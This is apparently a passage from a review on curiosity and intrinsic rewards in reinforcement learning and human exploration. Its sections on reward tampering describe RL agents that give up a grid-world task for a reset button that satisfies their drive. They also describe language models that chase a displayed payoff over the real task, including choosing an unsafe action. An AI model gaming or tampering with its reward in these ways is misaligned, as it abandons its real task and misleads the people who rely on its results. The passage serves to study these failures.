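The two best programs were new, as far as Alet and colleagues knew. One was very simple, and the other was complicated enough that they thought a person would have been unlikely to invent it. Both matched or outperformed published curiosity methods on tasks that ranged from navigating a grid to landing a spacecraft and controlling simulated walking and hopping robots.

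Alet and colleagues designed their search to find programs that transfer between environments. A building block that processed images in one environment could process a list of joint angles in another, so the same program could run on agents with different senses and actions. A program also had to do well in simple environments before they tried it in difficult ones. They accept that this may discard programs that excel only in complex environments, because they want programs that work everywhere.

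Of the searches in this section, this one gives the best evidence that a selected drive can be useful outside its original setting. A varied selection environment appears to favour drives that also work in other environments. But success across standard tasks doesn't show that a drive will still work when a new trap is present. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* adds such a trap, a reset action.

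The result is weaker evidence that evolution would find curiosity unaided. The first part of each program had no access to the task reward, so anything it produced was an intrinsic reward by construction. Alet and colleagues built the language from the parts of existing curiosity methods and made sure it could express those methods. The search found good new combinations of these parts, but it could not show that a search without them would have arrived at curiosity.

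### Novelty first

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the best order in which to introduce three drives. The drives were loosely modelled on human development. "Agency" paid 1 whenever an action changed the agent's position, direction or what it was carrying. "Novelty" paid 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state. "Reactivity" paid more the closer the agent was to the goal. The full reward was

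r = r_task + 0.003·[ α(t)·r_agency + β(t)·r_novelty + γ(t)·r_reactivity ]

Here γ(t) is a weight, not the discount factor. Each of the three weights could change during training and took its values from five adjustable points, so a schedule was a list of 15 numbers. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for good schedules over 15 generations of 12 candidates. The agents had to find a key and open a locked door in one of two small grid worlds, and the search scored them on task reward alone.

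To test transfer, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba took the best schedule from each search and trained new agents with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run. One of the ten seeds was the one used in the search. The tasks and learning algorithm stayed the same. The table shows the average task reward and its standard deviation across seeds.

| Source of the schedule | Door and key | Key corridor |
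|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 ± 0.135 | 0.871 ± 0.094 |
| CMA-ES | 0.714 ± 0.139 | 0.902 ± 0.105 |
| xNES | 0.672 ± 0.139 | 0.755 ± 0.223 |
| DE | 0.730 ± 0.119 | 0.266 ± 0.408 |
| L-SHADE | 0.744 ± 0.083 | 0.266 ± 0.408 |

All four searches put most weight on novelty at the start of training, in both tasks. This supports the view that early curiosity helps, but less strongly than four matching results would suggest. In the key corridor, the best score never improved after the first generation, so the search only picked the best of the starting candidates. The schedules were also limited to three drives, one of which indicated how close the agent was to the goal.

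The advantage over task reward alone was small compared with the variation between seeds, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test it for statistical significance. The failures were much larger. With the DE and L-SHADE schedules for the key corridor, agents scored zero on seven of the ten seeds and averaged about 0.89 on the other three, close to the result for task reward alone.

Those two schedules kept novelty dominant until the end of training, while the more successful ones shifted towards reactivity. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba suspects that the two schedules also put too much total weight on the three drives and so suited only the seed the search had used to select them. The selection environment was a single sequence of random numbers, and changing only that sequence could make a drive fail.

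Two of the three hand-designed schedules did even worse. One kept the three weights equal, and the other followed the supposed human order of agency, then novelty, then reactivity. Agents trained with either scored zero in both tasks, while agents without any of the drives did well. The third schedule reversed the human order. Its agents also scored zero in the door-and-key task but averaged 0.628 in the key corridor, better than DE and L-SHADE but worse than task reward alone. These results suggest that a mixture of plausible drives is not safe by default.

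### Has a search selected a drive for control?

Agency is the closest thing to empowerment in these experiments, but the two are only loosely similar. Empowerment measures how many distinguishable effects an agent could produce, while agency rewards the agent for producing any effect at all. An agent can therefore collect the agency reward at every step by turning around on the spot.

An agent could even get more reward from turning than from finishing the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 0.003·α per step is worth up to 0.3·α in a long episode, while finishing the task is worth at most 1 and ends the turning reward. Not finishing could therefore be the better choice when α is above about 3.3, and the search allowed values up to about 10. This might explain some of the zero scores, but Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba does not report what the failing agents were doing.

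The searches gave agency little support. The researcher supplied it as a drive, none of the evolved schedules started with it as the dominant drive, and the study did not test what happened when agency alone was removed. The boxes are also a weak example of agency. Opening one affects the world, but the selected reward was specific to boxes and would not have motivated the agent to control anything else.

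Research on empowerment generally starts from the formula. Belikov shows how to turn it into a reward for each step:

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

The agent trains a network q to identify which action a led from state s to state s′, and π(a | s) is the probability that its policy chooses a in s. The reward is high when an action was hard to predict in advance but easy to identify from its result. If an agent picks one of four moves at random in an open grid cell, the network can identify the move with certainty, so the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, which equals the cell's empowerment.

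Alet and colleagues' language included networks that infer an action in this way, because Pathak and colleagues' features depend on such networks. Alet and colleagues' search may therefore have come close to an empowerment reward, but they describe its two best results as curiosity algorithms. Belikov thinks that evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences, since organisms don't receive a reward function from nature. None of the searches described here shows that these preferences included a general drive for control.

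## A searched drive tested on a shortcut it had never met

A search can reject a harmful drive only if the harm appears in the environments used to score candidates. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents a hand-designed drive and an action that immediately satisfied it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, by the same author, repeats the test with a drive that a search had selected in tasks without that action.

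Metoyer pre-registered both studies, writing down the predictions and statistical tests before running the experiments. Metoyer posted the protocol for the searched drive publicly before the search began, but only Metoyer's own records show when Metoyer wrote the one for the hand-designed drive.

### Changing the reward instead of earning it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the reward its designer intended. Sensors or a program collect information about the world, and a reward function turns it into a number. An agent can tamper with either the information or the function.

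In their running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, earning a point for each diamond in a goal area and losing one for each rock. An agent that rewrote the scoring program so that rocks counted as diamonds would be tampering with the reward function. If the program used a camera, an agent that held up a picture of diamonds to it would be tampering with the function's input, and the program would still work as written.

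Everitt and colleagues count an experiment on rats as a real case of tampering with the reward function. Each rat had an electrode in its brain that delivered pleasure when the rat pressed a button, and the rats pressed it so often that they neglected food and sleep.

An agent games a reward when it collects reward in an unintended way without altering the process that computes it. By this definition, an agent that keeps changing television channels is gaming its curiosity reward, because the pictures really are hard to predict.

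Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and would observe more reward by doing so. We can use this definition to identify which actions would increase observed reward, but not to predict what a particular learning algorithm will end up doing, and the two differed in Metoyer's experiments.

### A reward with a ceiling

The hand-designed drive has three needs, called explore, grasp and open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that grows by a small amount g at every step. Events in the game relieve them. A view the agent has not yet seen in the current game lowers the explore need by 0.1, picking up an object empties the grasp need, and opening or closing a door empties the open need. The agent's intrinsic reward is the fall in the sum of the squared needs:

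D = h_explore² + h_grasp² + h_open²

r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}

Each need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key straight away would earn about 0.25, and the first new view earns about 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09. The agent loses reward as its needs grow. With g = 1/160, it loses 3 × (0.50625² − 0.5²), or about 0.019, on an opening step when nothing happens.

Over a game of T steps, the rewards add up to

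(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the ends remain. Mathematicians call this telescoping. D_T is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so the total can never exceed D₀ = 0.75, whatever the agent does. Discounting does not raise the limit. Collecting the terms again gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)·Σ γ^{t−1}·D_t − γ^{T−1}·D_T

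where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1, and everything after D₀ is zero or negative.

By contrast, an agent with prediction-error curiosity gets reward from a fair coin for as long as it keeps tossing. Some researchers have therefore proposed bounded rewards as safer targets. If an exploit can yield only a fixed amount of reward, an agent should have little reason to give up its task for it.

### A button that satisfies every need

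Metoyer tested the drive in MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid and can take seven actions, one of which, "done", has no effect in this task. Success earns a task reward of 1, minus a small deduction for the time taken.

In half the runs, Metoyer changed "done" so that it set all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, because it changes the needs fed into the formula but not the formula itself. A press on the first step earns the full 0.75, but later presses bring no lasting gain. With g = 1/160, each need grows back to 0.0625 in the ten steps after a press, so the agent loses 3 × 0.0625², or about 0.012. Pressing again then returns exactly that amount.

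The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. Metoyer ran it with and without advantage normalisation, a common setting that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience. The table shows how many of 20 seeds solved DoorKey, meaning the agent succeeded in at least 90% of games at the end of training.

| Growth per step | Normalization | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
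|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| Total of 80 | | 71 | 2 |

In an easier task, KeyCorridorS3R1, all 20 seeds succeeded without the reset and none with it. Metoyer had predicted six.

The agents gave up the task even though solving it would have given them more reward. An agent that fails gets no task reward, so its total cannot exceed 0.75. Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts of each task and calculated the reward an agent would get by following it. In DoorKey with g = 1/160, the lowest discounted total for any layout was 1.42. With the reset available, the best of the routes Metoyer compared used it once or twice and then solved the task, for a total of at least 1.46 at either growth rate.

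At every growth rate used in training, each layout had at least one solution that beat the limit. The margin was smallest at g = 1/20, a rate at which no agent had the reset. The needs grew so fast that the shortest route earned 0.75 or less on 35 layouts, and Metoyer had to add a drop and a second pickup of the key to beat the limit. Metoyer did these calculations after the experiments, and they assume a player who can see the whole grid, which the agents could not.

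When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the same layouts, they received a total reward of about 0.7, less than half the reward for a good solution. Almost all of it was intrinsic reward, which reached 93% to 96% of the maximum available from the drive.

Metoyer also found gaming in DoorKey, in runs without the reset. When the needs grew quickly, many agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. None did so at a growth rate of g = 1/160, but 18 of 20 did at g = 1/30. This did not help the agents either. The other two needs stayed near their maximum, and at g = 1/20 these agents averaged a discounted return of −0.94. With normalization off, the habit disappeared, and in KeyCorridorS3R1 it appeared early in training and then faded.

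### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press, with g = 1/160 and normalization on.

| Price per press | Solved, of 20 | Share of late steps spent pressing | Average success over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 0.147 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 0.601 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 0.816 |
| No reset action | 20 | 0.0% | 0.901 |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough for the agents to solve the task again in every seed, although they learned more slowly than without the reset. Metoyer had predicted that they would solve it in only three. That prediction was one of nine hypotheses, out of the study's 23, that the results did not support.

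The speed at which the needs grow back helps explain the jump between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1. If nothing else relieves the needs, they take about ten steps after a press to grow back enough for another press to earn 0.01, and about thirty to earn 0.1. At the higher penalty, an agent that presses at random loses reward on most of its presses and can quickly learn to stop.

With a free reset available, the drive was worse than no drive. In the same setting, 11 of 20 seeds solved DoorKey with task reward alone, but only one did with the drive and the reset. Without the reset, all 20 seeds solved it with the drive.

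Most of that help came from the events Metoyer had chosen to reward, a choice that built prior knowledge of the task's key and door into the drive. Needs that refill and the urge to explore added little. Agents whose needs never grew learned about as fast as those whose needs did. When Metoyer tested the explore need alone, its average success was 0.387 at the slower of two growth rates and 0.060 at the faster. A novelty bonus for views rarely seen in the current game averaged 0.702.

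### A search over four events

The searched drive starts from less specific events, namely a new view, a pickup, a drop, and a toggle (any change to a door, or the opening of a box). Each has its own need with three adjustable settings. The relief s is how far the event lowers the need, the growth g is how fast the need refills, if at all, and the weight w says how much the need counts:

V = Σ w_k·h_k²

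The reward is again the fall from one step to the next. A weight can be negative, in which case the agent loses reward when an event relieves that need. A candidate drive is a list of twelve numbers.

Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each. One used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell curve and shifts the curve towards those that score well. The other drew candidates at random. Metoyer used each candidate to train agents on DoorKey and on UnlockPickup, where the agent unlocks a door and picks up a box, with three seeds per task. A candidate's score was its agents' average success rate over all of training, so faster learning scored higher. Metoyer then trained agents with the three best candidates from each search, using ten new seeds per task, and kept the best performer from each search.

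The drive selected from CMA-ES has positive weights on all four events: 0.554 for new views, 0.632 for pickups, 0.966 for drops and 0.406 for toggles. All needs start at 0.5, so its rewards can't total more than 0.25 times the sum of the weights, or about 0.64. Only the need for new views refills, which takes about 258 steps. Each of the other needs empties at the first event and stays empty, so the drive rewards only the first pickup (about 0.16), the first drop (0.24) and the first toggle (0.10) of a game.

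Metoyer tested this drive on KeyCorridorS3R2, which neither search had used and which is a harder version of the earlier KeyCorridor task. The table gives the average success rate over training for 20 new seeds.

| Reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| With novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| With drive from random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
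| With drive from CMA-ES | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| With hand-designed drive | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

On the held-out task, the drive from CMA-ES beat task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the drive from random search by margins too large to attribute to chance. On the two training tasks, the searched drives performed too similarly to rank. A single drive from each search is not enough to show that one search method is better.

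The hand-designed drive did even better on the held-out task, solving all 20 seeds while the drive from CMA-ES solved four. But for that task, Metoyer had tied its needs to the events that matter. Only picking up a key relieved the grasp need, and only opening the door that started out locked relieved the open need. In UnlockPickup, where its pickup and door events were as general as those of the searched drives, it did much worse than the searched drives.

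KeyCorridorS3R2 has several closed doors. Metoyer suspects, but did not test, that the searched drive gives its only toggle reward for opening the first of them, leaving the agent no incentive to reach the locked one. The search was run in DoorKey, which has only one door, so a single toggle reward and a reward for each door would have had the same effect there.

The gain is good evidence that a searched drive can help outside the tasks used to select it, as the results of Alet and colleagues also suggest. It is unclear how far this benefit extends, because the only held-out task also involves fetching a key and opening a door.

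### The reset action returns

Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the drive from CMA-ES. For some agents the "done" action did nothing, and for others it was a free reset. Metoyer had used a simple rule to fix the prediction before seeing any results. A reset on the first step gives a reward equal to V at the start, which is 0.64 for this drive. Since that is positive, learning should collapse.

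Adding the reset cut average success from 0.829 to 0.136 and the number of seeds that solved the task from 20 to four. The agents' average intrinsic reward per game rose only from 0.592 to 0.637, while most of them lost a task reward that is close to 1 for a quick solution.

With task reward alone, agents had averaged a success of 0.286 on DoorKey, in runs with different seeds. About 0.543 of the total fall of 0.693 therefore matches what the agents would have lost if Metoyer had removed the drive, and the other 0.150 is additional harm.

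The selected settings may explain why the drive stops helping. Once an agent presses the button, the needs for pickups, drops and toggles are empty for the rest of the game, so finding the key or opening the door earns no intrinsic reward. An agent that chooses among seven actions at random has a 21% chance of getting through ten steps without a press, so it will usually have lost the reward for the key before reaching it. The hand-designed drive has nearly the same problem. With g = 1/160, picking up the key ten steps after a reset earns about 0.004 instead of 0.25.

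This looks like a latent flaw, because the reward formula treats a need the agent met by finding a key the same as one it set to zero. Neither search could have penalised this, since no candidate ever encountered a reset.

Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the selection environment. Metoyer did not repeat the search with the reset button present, so it is unknown whether this would work for drives of this kind. The search space does contain drives that give no reward for a first press, namely those whose weights add up to zero or less. But candidates with positive weights on pickups and toggles tended to score best in the search, so making the drive safe might mean giving up some of its usefulness.

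### Tampering or failure to learn

The agents with the searched drive pressed the button on 7.9% of steps in the last tenth of training, although "wireheading" suggests an agent that cannot stop pressing it. An agent choosing at random would press it on one step in seven, or 14.3%. Metoyer had defined "wireheading-like" behaviour in advance as more than one press per game and worse results than with task reward alone. The agents met both conditions, but Metoyer concedes that the first means little, because a random agent would also meet it in a long game.

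Their choices also stayed fairly random. Late in training, the policy's entropy was 1.516 nats, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 4.6 of the seven actions, compared with 1.5 for agents without the reset. Agents with the reset and the hand-designed drive chose even more randomly, with an equivalent of 6.3 to 6.9 actions. These agents usually picked up the key during a game of more than 600 steps, but they opened the door in only 14% to 17% of games.

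With the hand-designed drive and the reset, 79 of the 80 seeds reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of two million training steps. Of those, 77 later failed, and only seven of the 77 had shown even modest success before declining. The other 70 seem to have found the goal by luck and never learned from it.

Still, the agents responded to the button. With the hand-designed drive, they ended up pressing it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew fast. A policy that had learned nothing would press equally often in both cases. With normalization on, pressing also rose well above chance early in training, to 71% of steps at the faster growth rate, then fell again.

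A nearly random policy with a reset button already collects most of the reward the drive can give. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that the rare reward for reaching the goal then gets lost among the button's constant small rewards and penalties. Normalization might make this worse by scaling the learning signal to those frequent pulses. This can't be tested with the runs that lacked normalization, because PPO without it failed to learn DoorKey from task reward alone.

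Both studies used essentially one configuration of one algorithm, PPO. That configuration includes a small bonus for keeping the policy random, and with a different bonus value the agents might have settled on a solution. It is therefore safer to conclude that an easily satisfied drive can stop PPO from learning a small task than that agents prefer satisfying the drive to doing the task. Metoyer is the sole author of both studies, and no other group has yet confirmed the results.

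### The snake and the drug

An earlier experiment meant to produce addiction in a learning agent has a similar problem. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) used the game Snake, in which a snake grows with each seed it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gave k times as much reward as a seed but lengthened the snake by u cells instead of one. A greedy snake would get more reward at once but then be too long to manoeuvre.

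They took the idea from a model of human addiction by A. David Redish. In ordinary learning, the brain compares the reward it gets with the reward it predicted, and the difference shrinks as the prediction improves. Redish proposed that drugs such as cocaine produce a surge in this difference that no prediction can cancel, so the estimated value of taking the drug keeps rising. The drug in Snake instead gives a larger reward of the ordinary kind, which the agent can learn to predict.

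Behzadan and colleagues derived conditions under which addiction should appear. On a grid of n by n cells, with a snake of initial length L₀ and a discount factor γ, it is sufficient that

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

They also require k < u, so that the drug gives less reward per cell of added length than a seed does. In the experiment, n was 8, L₀ was 4 and γ was 0.9, so the right-hand side of the first condition is 60. They report that k = 6 and u = 8 satisfy both conditions, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is about 5.6. Meeting the first condition would take a k above 55, and u would have to be even larger, so a single dose would nearly fill the grid. A later version of the paper, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2019), uses the same values.

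The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent could become addicted without meeting it, but the results are weak evidence of addiction. Agents in the games with a rewarding drug scored less than agents in a game where the drug did nothing. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Their scores may have been lower because the game was harder, since each dose added four or eight cells to the snake. A drug that lengthened the snake but gave no reward would have been a useful control. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have got stuck in a mediocre strategy that more exploration would fix.

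The snake also never interfered with the process that computes its reward, so this was not tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. Metoyer's reset is a clearer case of tampering, and the comparison with and without the reset is much cleaner.

### New agents and trained ones

Every agent that Metoyer trained with the reset had it from the start, so the experiments show what happens when an agent learns from a flawed reward with a shortcut available, but not what a trained agent would do if the shortcut appeared later. The agents that learned DoorKey with the searched drive and no reset suggest an answer. By the end of training, they chose "done" on 0.004% of steps. If someone had stopped their learning and then turned "done" into a reset, they would almost never have chosen it and would presumably have kept solving the task. An agent that kept learning might eventually discover the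 reset, but it would already have a working policy when it did.

Presses are also easy to count in a grid world. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) warns that a language model could learn to inflate its evaluation in ways that are harder to notice.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, tested language models that were shown a running display of their own payoff. After reinforcement learning on invented money tasks, the models pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task they had not been trained on. When the researchers rewrote the display, the models' choices followed it. Models trained without the display kept to the real task.

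The training included nothing about safety, yet a model that otherwise always took a safe action switched to an unsafe one when the display showed a reward for it, and switched back once the researchers hid the display. The models read the display without altering it, so this is not tampering either. It is closer to an acquired goal, because the preference for whatever the display rewarded had become part of the policy and carried over to new tasks.

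## People exploring a random environment in the laboratory

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) put people in a maze that contained a version of the noisy TV. They wanted to know whether noise attracts people as it attracts some curiosity-driven machines and, if so, whether the attraction fades.

### A maze of images

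The maze had 61 states, each an image on a computer screen, and three of them were goals. At each of the other 58, the participant clicked one of three grey disks below the image, and another image appeared. Participants did not know how many images there were or how they were connected. The researchers also refused to say whether the maze had any randomness.

Six images formed a route to the goal. At each, one disk led a step closer and another led to one of two trap images, whose only exit led back to the start of the route. The remaining disk usually left the participant in the same place, but at the fourth image it led to a region of 50 images that contained no goal. In this random region, one disk, always in the same position, led back to the fourth image. The other two led to another of the 50 images, picked at random. A participant could therefore call up picture after picture, much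 like an agent with a remote control.

Participants had seen all three goal images and knew which was worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. They had to find a goal five times, and the same goal could count more than once. Each search, or episode, began at the first or second image, so anyone who knew the route needed only five or six clicks.

For each participant, the program chose at random which goal lay at the end of the route. The final disk could also lead to the other two goals, but with a combined probability of about one in 100 million, so in practice each person found the same goal every time.

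The goal that people found in the first episode therefore determined their incentive to keep looking. Someone who found the 2-franc goal could earn 8 francs over the remaining four episodes by returning to it, or up to 16 by finding the 4-franc goal instead. Someone who found 3 francs could gain at most 4 more by searching, and someone who found 4 francs could gain nothing. Modirshanechi and colleagues call the expectation of finding something better "reward optimism".

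The researchers recruited 63 people through the website of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and analysed 57, with 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group. Two of the six they left out did not finish. The other four, three of them from the 4-franc group, had taken more than three times their group's average number of clicks in the later episodes, which the researchers treated as a sign of inattention. These four may well have been inattentive, but a curiosity trap could also produce a very long search with nothing to gain, so the researchers may have excluded the clearest cases of one.

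### Who kept going back

Participants learned to avoid the traps during the first episode, before they had received any money. Between the first and second halves of that episode, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random region rose by about as much. Part of that rise is to be expected, because participants had to get past three other images before they could enter the region.

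In episodes 2 to 5, people who had found a less valuable goal searched for longer and spent more of their time in the random region. Both measures had a correlation of about −0.5 with the goal's value. The program had assigned the values at random, so this is good evidence that the prospect of more money increased exploration.

The 2-franc group showed no sign of giving up. Their searches were about as long in the fifth episode as in the second, and the data were 3.7 times as likely without a trend as with one. This evidence is modest because it comes from 21 people with four searches each, and it covers the length of the whole search, not just the time in the random region.

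Continuing to search was also reasonable for this group, as Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge. The participants knew that better goals existed and could not have known that these were practically out of reach. The researchers consider it a mistake that so much of the search took place in the random region, when participants could in theory have worked out how it was built and lost interest. But working that out takes a long time. A person would need about 220 random clicks, on average, just to see all 50 images, and many more to try every disk.

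The 4-franc group is a better test because its members already had the best goal. They explored least, but some still spent a noticeable share of their time in the random region. Within the task, this behavior fits the definition of a curiosity trap.

To check whether being lost explained this behaviour, the researchers gave participants a sheet of images from the maze at the end and asked them to draw the links between them. At least 75% of participants drew each link on the path from the traps to the last image before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. The sheet also included one image from the random region and one that had never appeared in the maze. About 28% connected the random image to the fourth image on the route, while nobody connected the unfamiliar one to it. Half of those who drew the link had never made that jump, so they had apparently understood that the fourth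 image led to the region as a whole.

Most people therefore knew most or all of the route by the end. But the test came after the fifth episode, so some of them may have learned the route late and been partly lost in the second or third episode.

### Which drive fits the choices

To find out what attracted people to the region, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning models to their clicks. Each model estimates how much money every disk will eventually lead to (Q_ext) and how much intrinsic reward (Q_int). It then chooses disk a at image s with a probability proportional to

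exp[ β_ext·Q_ext(s, a) + β_int·Q_int(s, a) ]

The two weights could change after the first episode and differ between the three groups. Three of the models used different intrinsic rewards:

- Novelty is −log p(s_t), where p(s_t) is how large a share of all images seen so far were this one.
- Surprise is the surprisal from the television experiment, −log p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which depends on the previous image and the disk clicked.
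- Information gain is how much a click changes the model's estimates of where the disk leads.

The fourth model had no intrinsic reward, but it could start with high hopes of finding money behind disks it had not tried.

The three intrinsic rewards differ in the random region. Once an agent knows the region well, it still gets a surprise reward for random clicks, as it did for watching the television, but its information gain falls towards zero.

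This novelty bonus lasts because it depends only on how rare an image is compared with the others, whereas the bonuses in earlier sections shrink with every visit. Suppose a participant has made 400 clicks, half leading to the random region and half to the eight other images. Each random image has come up about four times, or 1% of the total, so its novelty is −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6. Each of the other images has come up about 25 times, which gives 2.8. After 4,000 clicks in the same proportions, these values would be the same. The random region contains 50 of the 58 images, so its images remain rarer than average until the agent has spent about 86% of its time there.

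Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested how well it predicted the other participants' clicks. The novelty-seeking model did best for most people and in all three groups, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty-seeking model also came closest to reproducing 43 statistics of the human data, such as the share of time spent in the random region. It predicted more than 40% of individual clicks correctly in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

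The formulas suggest why. An agent seeking information gain should explore less as it learns, but the 2-franc group did not. An agent seeking surprise has no intrinsic reason to leave the region, whereas one seeking novelty becomes less interested if it stays long enough for the other images to be relatively rare. However, the models differ less in practice than in theory. The region has 100 random disks, each with its own outcomes to learn, so an agent seeking information gain would also have reason to stay for a while. Both rival drives approximately reproduced several patterns in the data.

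The models with an intrinsic reward each had 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe these models as ways of summarising thousands of clicks. Novelty was the best of four candidates, but the researchers say they cannot be confident that people were actually seeking it. They also built the models so that the weights varied by group, so the evidence that optimism increases exploration comes from the random assignment of goals, not from the models.

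*Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration*, a January 2025 preprint of the paper, suggests why people might use such a drive. Judging novelty only requires keeping track of how often each image has appeared, whereas calculating information gain requires a model of where every disk leads. A rule that needs little computation could be a sensible choice for a brain with limited computing power, even if it sometimes wastes time.

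### Novelty in a maze without noise

The same laboratory had already tested people in a maze with no randomness. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) asked 12 participants to find the shortest path to a goal through ten images with four disks each. Someone choosing disks at random would have needed about 10,000 clicks to reach the goal. The participants needed 118 on average the first time, although nothing told them whether they were getting closer.

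Novelty can explain how they did it. Xu and colleagues estimated the frequency of an image as (C + 1)/(t + 11), where C is the number of times it has appeared, t is the total number of images seen, and 11 is the number of states including the goal. Novelty is again the negative logarithm of the frequency. After 100 steps, a trap that has appeared 40 times has a novelty of −log(41/111) ≈ 1.0, and an image that has never appeared has a novelty of −log(1/111) ≈ 4.7. Most wrong clicks led back to the traps, so the least familiar images were those nearest the goal. A person who preferred unfamiliar images would therefore move towards the goal without knowing where it was.

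Surprise is different from novelty. If your flatmate tells you that the fridge has gone for repair, the kitchen without it is novel but not surprising. After the fifth episode, Xu and colleagues secretly swapped two images. Participants then took 68 clicks on average to find the goal again, fewer than the first time. The best fit to the data assumed that surprise made them learn faster from the unexpected results. Novelty again explained their exploration better than a search for surprise or uncertainty did.

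The two experiments suggest that the same drive can be useful in one maze and wasteful in another. In the 2021 maze, rare images marked the way to the goal. In the later one, most of the rare images were in a region with no goal. This is only a comparison between studies with different people and instructions, and 12 participants is a small number.

People may also seek novelty because they expect it to lead to reward. In *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Gershman and Niv (2015) propose that people infer the value of an untried option from their experience with other options. A diner who has eaten well at most restaurants in a town has reason to expect a good meal at a new one. On this account, a bias towards novelty can come from general knowledge about an environment, without any reward for novelty itself.

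This could explain some of the behaviour of the 2-franc group, who knew that something better existed. But the random region offered dozens of new images and no money, so people who generalised from it should have come to expect less from the next image. Their searches stayed about the same length, which counts somewhat against this explanation, as do the visits by people who had already found 4 francs. The model that assumed people were optimistic about every untried disk, with no intrinsic reward, also fitted worse than the novelty-seeking model. However, that assumption is cruder than Gershman and Niv's idea, so the comparison does not rule theirs out.

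### People who follow their progress

Other experiments suggest that people can recognise when they are not learning. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game. Players guessed which of two foods each monster liked, and the monsters belonged to four families. In the easiest family, the food depended on the only feature that varied. Another family added an irrelevant feature, and a harder one required players to combine two features. In the last family, the program picked the answer at random every time.

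After 15 compulsory guesses with each family, players made 250 guesses with whichever families they liked. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could play as they pleased. The table shows how each group divided its guesses.

| Family | Told to learn | Free to play |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature and a distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
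| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people with a learning goal spent the most time on the one family they could learn nothing from. They also learned more overall. Of those told to learn, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of those free to play.

Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of each family as

U = w_PC·PC + w_LP·LP

where PC is the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses and LP is the change in that share between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. A person with a negative w_PC prefers difficult families, including the random one, where about half of all guesses are wrong however long the person practises. A person with a positive w_LP prefers families where their results are changing. The model with both terms fitted better than either term alone for more than 70% of people in each group, so most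 players seem to have paid some attention to their progress.

People who mainly followed progress spent less time on the random family than people who mainly sought difficulty, and more of them mastered all three learnable families (64% compared with 35%). The researchers grouped people by the choices they had made, so another difference between the groups, such as skill, could explain part of the gap.

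Following progress only partly protects against noise. If someone compares their accuracy on seven guesses at a random family with their accuracy on the next eight, luck alone will typically shift it by about 26 percentage points, which can look like progress.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) let people move between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People tended to stay where they were making more progress. When they left, both the progress they expected and how novel the next environment looked affected where they went. In simulations, Gruaz et al. (2024), in *Merits of curiosity*, likewise treat novelty and information gain as two main dimensions of curious behaviour.

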